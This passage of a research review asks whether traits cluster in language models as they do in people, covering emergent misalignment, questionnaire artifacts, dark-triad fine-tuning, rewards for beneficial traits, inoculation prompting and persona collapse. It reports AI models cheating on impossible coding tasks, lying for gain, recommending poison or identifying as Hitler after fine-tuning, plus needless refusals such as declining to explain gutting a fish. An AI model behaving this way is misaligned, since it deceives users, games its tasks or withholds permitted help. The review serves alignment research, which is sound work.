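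*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, makes that comparison. The researchers obtained a model that gave bad answers only about medicine by penalising it during training for any change in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training did not produce this narrow solution. The general solution fitted the training examples better for the same size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. These are measures of efficiency and stability rather than simplicity, but they help explain why training ends up at the general solution.

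They do not explain why a general solution is so readily available. Perhaps pretraining on human writing, which groups vices together, gives the model a pattern for badness that fine-tuning only has to strengthen. Efficiency and the training text would then be parts of the same explanation. But if any network would form such a pattern, whatever text it was trained on, human character would be a poor guide to what the pattern contains.

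### A model that stopped reading in 1930

Models trained on very different text could help separate these explanations. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one model, Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including novels, newspapers, patents and court cases, and another of the same design trained on modern web text. Talkie's training text included plenty of villains and perhaps a few rebellious machines, such as the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but hardly any computer code or writing about chatbots. The separation is imperfect because some later text slipped through. For example, Talkie can correctly give 1933 as the year Franklin Roosevelt became president.

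Levine and colleagues ask how much of what researchers believe about language models is true of human language in general, and how much is true only of the web. To test this for emergent misalignment, researchers could give Talkie and its twin the same narrow training in bad behaviour. If bad behaviour then spread equally in both models, hacker forums and modern stories about rogue AI could not be essential to the effect. Efficient learning would still be a possible cause, and so would fiction, since old novels also contain many villains.

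Researchers could learn more from which vices spread than from whether they spread. Writers before 1931 probably linked gambling and drink with dishonesty more closely than writers do now. If models learn from text which traits go together, training Talkie to recommend gambling should reduce its honesty more than its twin's. If traits cluster because of efficient learning alone, the period of the text should make little difference.

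### What survives the difference in causes

Models don't inherit genes, choose partners or grow up in violent homes. Reputation and mutual reinforcement have rough counterparts in training, but the counterpart of reputation works through text, and nobody has shown that traits in models reinforce each other as they may in people. These differences are enough to reject the boldest of the three readings of the analogy, that traits cluster in models because of the same causes as in people.

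The other two readings are that models learn from text how traits actually correlate, or how people believe they correlate. Neither requires the causes that link traits in humans to apply to models. Similarly, a person can learn from a table of statistics that smokers tend to drink more without having the genes that contribute to both habits.

Learning the correlations from text could even link traits in a model that don't affect each other in people. Height and intelligence correlate slightly in humans, partly perhaps because tall people and intelligent people tend to marry each other, but growing taller doesn't make anyone more intelligent. If a model has learned this correlation and treats its training examples as evidence about who it is, fine-tuning it to speak as a tall man might make its answers very slightly more intelligent.

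## Do language models' test answers show human trait structure?

If a language model has learned from text which traits go together, its answers to personality questionnaires might reflect that. Researchers have given these questionnaires to dozens of models, asking some to answer as themselves and others to play a particular person. The answers correlate with one another, often more strongly than people's do, but much of the correlation has little to do with character.

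### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being. The models saw one statement at a time and replied with a number. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model. The dimension that captured the most variation in the 45 scores accounted for 47.1% of it, and the next one for only 12.0%.

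By the formula for the first component's share, a share of 47.1% means that the average correlation among the scores is at most .46, compared with at most .25 among the Big Five in Digman's data. But they are not strictly comparable, because psychologists decide in advance which answers count towards extraversion, whereas Plisiecki's team weighted the answers by the strongest pattern in the models' own responses to each questionnaire. If the same answering habit dominates all 45 questionnaires, all 45 scores will mainly reflect that habit.

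To interpret the dimension, the team asked three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, to rate 300 of the statements on six properties. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. Both associations held when the team adjusted for the other five properties. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements followed the dimension.

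The researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed less with one another on some statements, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave these statements the most weight correlated at .864 with the main dimension. The team calculated both scores from the same ordinary answers, which makes the high correlation less impressive.

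Social desirability makes this dimension look a little like the human general factor of personality, but the two differ on claims about inner life. People vary in how anxious or sympathetic they are, but hardly anyone denies having feelings. A man who says that other people's misfortunes never move him is describing himself as callous, whereas the same answer from a model may only reflect its developers' training it to deny having feelings. The model may still be very helpful to someone in trouble, so its low empathy score is poor evidence of bad character.

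Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the dimension comes from post-training, in which companies teach models to be agreeable and not to pass themselves off as human. They doubt that companies adjust it on purpose, since models from the same company can score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Some models agree with almost anything, and others disagree with almost anything. Psychologists detect this by including statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". These invented answers use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

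| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Anxiety | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The anxiety estimate is the scale's midpoint plus half the difference between the two answers. The bias estimate is the average of the two answers minus the midpoint. A researcher who asked only about worrying would conclude that model A is as anxious as the anxious person.

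Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared the answers of 20,993 people and 56 models to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Agreement with statements that indicate neuroticism and agreement with statements that indicate its opposite correlated at −.82 among people and +.68 among models. For the other four traits, the correlation was also negative among people and positive among models.

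If ρ is this correlation, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the lasting differences between respondents. For neuroticism, that share is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it ranges from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models.

A bias this large can make unrelated traits appear to cluster. Suppose one questionnaire measures honesty and another kindness, neither includes reversed statements, and the same bias accounts for 85% of the variance in models' scores on both. Even if honesty and kindness are unrelated, the scores will correlate at .85, because a model that agrees with every statement will seem both honest and kind. It will also seem cruel on a cruelty questionnaire, so a positive correlation between kindness and cruelty scores is a warning sign of this bias.

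The same bias makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average when almost all the items were scored in the same direction, and at about zero when the items were balanced between the two directions. People's answers also became less consistent on balanced measures, but the drop was much smaller.

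Most of the 56 models were fairly small, and five gave the same answer to all 300 statements. Leaving those five out lowered the models' correlations to between .55 and .74. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. The result may therefore apply less to the strongest current models, though ten models are too few to be sure.

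These percentages also describe only differences between models. If every company trained its model to be equally honest, honesty would contribute nothing to those differences, however honest the models were.

A bias toward agreeing with statements might explain part of the dimension that Plisiecki's team found. The team's ratings could explain why some statements followed the dimension more closely than others, but they would not reveal this bias, because it would affect all statements alike. The bias cannot explain the whole dimension, because agreement with some statements, including ones about impulsivity and loneliness, fell as scores on the dimension rose.

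### Playing real employees

A fixed bias matters less when one model plays many different people. If it adds a point to every character's answers, the correlations across characters stay the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 31 models playing assigned people, and in all of them the answers to opposite statements correlated negatively, as they should.

The comparison group was 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each of 37 models then role-played 100 of these employees based on only 11 facts about each, such as age, education and whether they were a manager.

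The models' answers were too coherent compared with real employees' answers. The researchers measured how strongly questions from two different scales correlated, relative to questions from the same scale. When this ratio reaches .85, the two scales are hard to tell apart. The ratio reached .85 for 33% of the pairs of scales in the employees' answers and for an average of 67% in the models'. The links between a good attitude to change and engagement, and between engagement and good performance, were also stronger in the models' answers. The combined effect of these two links was .16 in the employees and .42 in the median model.

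The researchers hypothesize that a model forms a single impression of the employee, such as "hardworking", and answers everything accordingly, much as human raters do under the halo effect. The format may also have made the answers more consistent, because the models answered all 68 questions in one reply and could match later answers to earlier ones. *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, found that when GPT-4 played real people with known Big Five scores, its answers were also more internally consistent than the people's own.

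The models did not exaggerate everything. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only whether an employee was a manager, the models' answers shifted by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing only the employee's gender shifted the answers by 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly. If the models were relying on stereotypes, those stereotypes concerned which qualities go together rather than what managers or women are like.

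### Villains who are all alike

Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues compared people and models on the dark and light traits in a 2026 *Ethics & Behavior* article. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, an essay in the newsletter Beautiful Minds by a co-creator of the light triad questionnaire, describes the study. The researchers used moral dilemmas designed to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. The data came from 404 people in China and 2,092 responses by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which played characters with high levels of particular traits.

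Among the human participants, darker traits went with lower sensitivity to moral norms and lighter traits with higher sensitivity. The models reproduced both patterns, but their dark characters had almost no sensitivity to norms, which was far more extreme than anything in the human data. Their Machiavellians, narcissists, psychopaths and sadists also responded in nearly the same way, even though the researchers had explained to the models how the traits differ, and the light characters were just as hard to tell apart.

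This looks like good evidence that models learn the stereotype, as in reading (c), rather than the facts, as in reading (b). In people, narcissism is only moderately correlated with the other dark traits, so a model with an accurate picture of people should have kept narcissists fairly distinct. The exaggerated correlations that Hsu, Chou and Chen found also suggest reading (c).

But there are other explanations. The people in the study had ordinary levels of these traits, while the models were playing characters defined by them. An amateur actor told to play a psychopath would probably also overdo it, even knowing that most callous people follow most rules. A fairer comparison would include people playing the same parts. The extreme scores could also hide real differences. If all four villains score near the bottom on regard for norms, the measure can't show that one is worse than another.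 Questionnaires given to people also barely separate Machiavellianism from psychopathy, so some of the merging may be accurate.

An earlier study found more variety, at least among good characters. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI “possesses” personality*, had GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 play good and evil characters at different levels, and compared 4,832 responses with those of 370 people. Good traits mattered more than evil ones for how closely the models' moral judgments resembled people's, and conscientiousness and integrity mattered most. These differences would be surprising if the models could play only one generic good character.

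Overall, the evidence favours reading (c) for characters that a model plays on request. These studies did not test whether fine-tuning brings out the same exaggerated characters.

### What models say and what they do

Questionnaires are useful for safety only if the answers predict behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, which is about what chance would produce.

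Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in to users. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed result in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Models told to have dark personalities made far fewer fair offers as proposers, but the prompts did not change models' choices as responders.

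Questionnaires also do not predict well what people do on a single occasion, and some of Han's tasks may not have measured a trait well. The honesty tasks, for instance, tested whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review. A sincere but poorly calibrated person would fail them. The largest models did somewhat better, and in one, Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links ran in the expected direction.

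Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a test closer to everyday use. They took real questions from users and advice columns, each with five possible replies that an earlier study had linked to particular values and traits. They then calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply. Two personality questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77, but their correlations with the likely replies averaged only .26 and .11. A ranking of five traits is a rough measure, but questionnaires that ranked ten values correlated only slightly better with the replies (.31 and .28). People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, did predict which replies they found closest to their own thinking.

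Part of the reason seems to be that it is easy to tell what questionnaire statements measure. When Song's team reworded them to make the trait less obvious, the models answered less consistently. A model can recognise that several statements are about kindness and agree with all of them without being any more likely to write a kind reply.

The answers also change with details that should not matter. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked open models the same questions in 250 different orders, with randomness in the output switched off. Even in models with over 400 billion weights, answers to a given question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. That is not large for a single question, and averaging over many questions would reduce it. More surprisingly, letting models reason before answering usually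 made their answers less stable. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which rewording a question could reverse a model's yes-or-no moral advice, far more readily than it changed people's.

### Which claims can questionnaires support?

Questionnaires can show which qualities a model attributes to itself, and these sometimes cluster. In Tosato's study, larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements alone would not explain this pattern, because it would have raised the scores for the bad traits too. But the study compared different models, so, as with the typists, it does not show that making one model more conscientious would also make it kinder.

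One of Han's experiments illustrates the risk. Across models and prompts, higher self-reported scores for self-control went with higher scores for agreeableness and openness. But when the researchers told models to be self-controlled, lower agreeableness and openness were among the signs that a model had been given that persona. The analysis held the other traits constant, so average scores may not have fallen, but the result doesn't support the idea that self-control brings the other virtues with it.

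Questionnaires are probably most useful for finding out what a model has learned about human character. Researchers can have one model play many ordinary people, asking each question separately and using equal numbers of statements that describe a trait and its opposite. They can then compare the correlations between traits with those in real people. If honesty and kindness correlate at .30 in people but at .70 in the characters the model plays, the model has learned an exaggerated link. To find out whether that link affects the model's own conduct, researchers would still have to train it to be less honest and see whether it became less kind to users.

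## Does training a model on one trait change the others as it would in a person?

The most direct way to find out how a model's traits are linked is to train the model on one trait and measure the others. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this with the dark triad in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, and also gave the tests to 318 people.

### Training one dark trait

Each training example asked a model how it would respond to a statement from a psychological questionnaire, and supplied whichever answer showed the dark trait most strongly, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. Half of the answers agreed and half disagreed, so a model could not do well by learning to agree with everything.

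Lulla and colleagues trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in this way. They then gave them the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets. These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trained trait | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
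| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Training on any one trait raised all three, and Machiavellianism was highest whichever trait the researchers trained. The 36 Machiavellian statements even raised psychopathy more than the psychopathy statements did (1.70 points versus 1.42). Training on the opposite answers lowered all three scores.

Training affected the other traits much more than human correlations would suggest. In Paulhus and Williams's sample of students, the three traits correlated at .25 to .50. If people's scores vary about equally on the three scales, and training spreads in proportion to the correlations, each untrained trait should rise a quarter to a half as much as the trained one. The untrained traits actually rose 0.56 to 1.15 times as much. Attempts to change one trait in people have rarely moved the others nearly this much.

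The links between traits in the models had roughly the same order of strength as in people. In Lulla's human sample, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than either was to narcissism, and training a model on either of them raised the other more than it raised narcissism. We would expect links in the right order but too strong if the models had learned an exaggerated version of the human pattern, as in reading (c).

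But part of the spread comes from how the models were trained. The narcissism set includes the statement "I find it easy to manipulate people", so narcissism training was partly training in Machiavellianism. The Machiavellianism and psychopathy sets each include a statement that recommends telling people what they want to hear. The training data also came with a prompt telling the model that it simulates personality profiles for psychological research, so the model may be role-playing its idea of a Machiavellian, much as the models in the previous section exaggerated the villains they played.

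### Empathy, dilemmas and lies

Training also changed scores outside the dark triad questionnaire. On an empathy scale where a high score means not taking pleasure in others' pain, the untrained models averaged 4.64 out of 5. Machiavellian training lowered this to 2.39, psychopathy training to 2.89 and narcissism training to 3.17. The ability to work out what others feel did not fall. It stayed about the same after Machiavellian training and rose from 3.62 to 4.16 after narcissism training.

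Lulla and colleagues also tested the models on two kinds of moral dilemma. In one, harming someone would bring about a greater good. In the other, harming someone was wrong by both its consequences and ordinary moral rules. Untrained models endorsed the harm in 50% of the first kind and 22% of the second. After Machiavellian training, they endorsed it in 71% and 54%.

Finally, the models chose whether to deceive someone for their own gain. Untrained models lied in 34% of these trials. The rate rose to 54% after narcissism training, 51% after psychopathy training and 48% after Machiavellian training.

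Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models closely mirror dark traits in people, which is true of the general direction but less so of the details. Among the human participants, Machiavellianism was linked to endorsing harm for a greater good and had almost no connection with endorsing unjustified harm, yet the Machiavellian models changed most on unjustified harm. For narcissism, the human data show little reliable pattern for the models to match. The study linked it to lying and to reading other people's feelings, but the researchers' statistical model predicted the narcissism of people it had not been fitted to slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone would have done.

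Training also changed the models' choices less than their self-descriptions. Machiavellian training shifted the Machiavellianism score by 37% of the scale's range, but lying by only 13 percentage points. The lies were choices in short written scenarios. After training, the models gave such brief, formulaic answers that they were poor at ordinary conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would treat a real user.

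### Good conduct spreads too

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the largest test so far of whether training a model on some good traits strengthens others. In 5% of the reinforcement learning, they rewarded replies that showed one of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing.

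The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and usefulness and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, its scores were an average of 9 percentage points higher. In a second experiment, the rewarded conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it became more honest in its written reasoning. When given programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, while the comparison model did so 14% of the time.

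Rewarding ordinary helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the improvement depended on rewarding good conduct, not on the subject matter. Part of the gain came from caution. The trained model refused in 24% of cases on the safety tests, compared with 13%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

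These results are good evidence that honesty about medicine can spread to honesty about code. In a person, this would be called consistency across situations, and the model seems to have more of it than the schoolchildren in Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. The results are weaker evidence that one virtue leads to another, because the training covered many virtues at once, as the school programme Positive Action did.

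Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether good behaviours go together across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found that they do, but only weakly. The average correlation between alignment tests was .11, lower than the .17 among the Big Five in Schimmack's online sample. Anyone who had looked only at that figure would have predicted that training a model on one trait would change the others little. As with the typists, differences between separately built models were a poor guide to what happens when one model changes.

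Training a model on beneficial traits may also limit how far the effects of later harmful training spread. The researchers fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Both became much worse at medicine, but on the OpenAI version of Betley's misalignment test, the score of the model with beneficial training fell by only .08, compared with .36 for the other. Because the other model had no reinforcement learning, the protection might come from any long course of reinforcement learning rather than from the beneficial traits.

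### One kind of goodness or several?

If models had a single dimension running from bad to good, it would matter little which good behaviour developers trained. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model that they had first trained only to be helpful. After that training, it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests.

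The researchers wrote four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories, which were consequentialism (do whatever has the best results), deontology (follow moral rules whatever the results) and virtue ethics. The fourth described a subordinate whose goals humans set. Another model then rewrote unsafe replies to fit each set. For example, one question was whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The original reply discussed traffic and cameras, and the rewritten one declined to help.

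Each narrow version's 500 safety examples all came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Safety still spread, and even the least successful narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original across weapons, misinformation and other subjects. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could get the same result by learning to refuse requests in general.

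Del Pinal and colleagues then asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks. A habit of refusing can't explain the results. Models trained on consequentialist refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and training on deontological refusals had the opposite effect. The virtue-ethics models agreed strongly with virtue ethics, but so had the original model. The subordinate outlook was the least clear in the models' answers, partly because the models trained on it hedged so often.

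Training a model on a few hundred refusals about harassment can therefore teach it a particular moral outlook as well as a general tendency to be good. The models may simply have picked up each theory's vocabulary from the reasons given in the rewritten replies. Even so, two equally well-behaved models could disagree about a hard case because the refusals they were trained on were worded differently. Two decent people can likewise disagree if one follows rules strictly and the other is a soft-hearted pragmatist.

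### Bad characters and bad advice

How far a trained behaviour spreads depends on what the training examples suggest about the speaker. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of corrupting a small model from Meta and one from Alibaba. They trained some copies on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and others on replies to the same kinds of question from an "evil" assistant that openly wanted to cause harm.

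Training on the evil replies produced strong misalignment on unrelated questions, while training on the incorrect advice produced almost none. The incorrect advice also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test, but the evil replies barely changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is a change of character rather than a spread of errors.

The comparison is a little unfair. Training on openly malicious replies teaches malice directly, so it is not very surprising that the model becomes malicious about other things. OpenAI's researchers had also produced broad misalignment by training GPT-4o on bad advice, so the near-zero result may depend on the model, the advice or Su's strict definition of misalignment, which excluded anything merely rude or wrong.

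Su and colleagues also trained a flatterer and a confident fabricator of facts, with more surprising results. In one version of the experiment, a code word in the prompt switched on the trained character. The trained trait then rose sharply, but the other two stayed low. A model can therefore learn to flatter without becoming malicious, or to invent facts without becoming a flatterer. This resembles the loose connections among human faults much more than Lulla's results do, perhaps because flattery, fabrication and malice overlap less in meaning than the three dark traits.

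### Permission to misbehave

In the original insecure-code experiment, misalignment almost disappeared when users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Researchers have since turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add a prompt that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then remove it afterwards.

The permission can be crude. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that learned insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once that instruction was removed, they showed no broad misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarises some experiments in which a suitable prompt let a model learn one of two traits that occurred together in the training data while suppressing the other. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which is getting a reward by cheating on a task. Models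 that learned to cheat in realistic training also became badly misaligned in other ways. When a prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, they still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment disappeared.

These results fit Marks and colleagues' comparison with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play. The researchers also apply the idea to much smaller faults. A developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions secret could train it to say either that it doesn't know them or that it can't reveal them. The first reply is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect a model trained on it to become more likely to lie in general.

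A child who has played a bully in a school play does not start bullying people whenever someone mentions the play, but a prompt can bring back an inoculated model's misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that "You are evil" does this easily, and that "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" do it to some degree.

*Conditional misalignment* reports similar relapses in models whose fine-tuning had led them to identify as Hitler. When one inoculation prompt told the model during training to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might, the models no longer identified as Hitler in ordinary use, and misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2%. But when the researchers used the same prompt again after training, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and with some other prompts 13% of answers were misaligned. In models trained with a different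 inoculation prompt, even an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless character made misalignment more common.

Permission therefore seems to tie the bad character to a context without preventing the model from learning it. The closest human parallel may be the policemen and doctors who separated their killing from their lives at home, although a few words can be enough to bring the bad character into a model's ordinary behaviour.

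### A new character or a damaged one?

This comparison with people assumes that training gives a model a different character. Costa and Vicente suspect that it also damages the model's ability to play characters at all, a failure they call persona-model collapse. If they are right, knowing how traits cluster in people won't help predict the behavior that results from this damage.

Researchers asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, the models' answers became much more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of answers before training, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The characters' answers also became less consistent. The typical spread in a character's answers to the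 same question roughly quadrupled with insecure code, but it also increased by about two and a half times with secure code, so much of this instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

The models remained generally competent. None lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts at looking up numbers in a table. Costa and Vicente also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen3, while it played different characters. After training on insecure code, the activity varied along fewer independent dimensions. This reduction was clear only in the last layers, where it was about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code.

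The paper's best evidence against a simple change of character is how the models answered when they weren't assigned a character to play. A toxic character should care little about harm and fairness, and the original models answered that way when told to play one. The models trained on insecure code mostly rated harm and fairness as very important, along with nearly everything else. Those answers don't seem to fit a toxic character, unless the character was answering dishonestly.

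Collapse cannot fully explain the results, though. A model that had only become worse at maintaining characters would give erratic answers, and it isn't clear why so many of them would praise dictators or recommend poison. Collapse also doesn't easily explain why inoculation helps. The insecure code is the same whether or not a prompt permits it, so if the code itself did the damage, permission should not help much. Researchers could test the collapse explanation by giving Costa and Vicente's questionnaires to inoculated models. Costa and Vicente now say that the Assistant can turn darker at the same time as all the model's characters become cruder.

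That combination would also help explain Lulla's results. If fine-tuning makes characters cruder, a model trained to be Machiavellian may lose the distinctions between Machiavellians, narcissists and psychopaths. Its traits would then cluster more tightly than any person's, without the model having learned that they go together so closely.

### Is correlated goodness good news?

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training a model to behave well in one respect may improve its behavior in others, which could make relatively weak AI systems more useful than they had expected. They doubt this matters much for superintelligence, because a model's idea of goodness may not match actual goodness and may not be what drives its behavior.

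As an example of the mismatch, they mention an older Llama model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. A slightly wrong idea of goodness does little harm in a chatbot, but they doubt the result would be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could.

In discussing what drives a model, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT says nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but has then encouraged them. They think that when a little training can turn a model virtuous or vicious, the model is changing masks, and that what matters is whatever chooses the mask.

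Nobody has to build a system that pursues its imperfect idea of the good without limit, and decent people don't live that way either. The traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded include accepting correction and avoiding irreversible harm. If those traits spread as widely as honesty seems to, people would have a chance to notice that a model's idea of goodness was slightly off and fix it.

Some personas are harder to displace than others. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from .40 to .14. The score of the model with beneficial training fell only from .46 to .34, and that model responded just as well as the comparison model to a prompt asking for careful advice. If Marks and colleagues' operating-system view is right, no separate agent chooses which persona the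 model adopts.

This is a good reply for models that people can still test and retrain. It is much weaker for a superintelligence, because it depends on the model staying willing to accept correction in situations very unlike its training, and that willingness was one of the weaker traits when Jagadeesh and colleagues tested recent models. The extra refusals in everyday chats also resemble the fish example on a small scale. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that experiments on today's models can't settle what a far more capable one would do, but "minor" seems too low a rating for a method that made a model cheat less at programming by rewarding good conduct in conversations about health.
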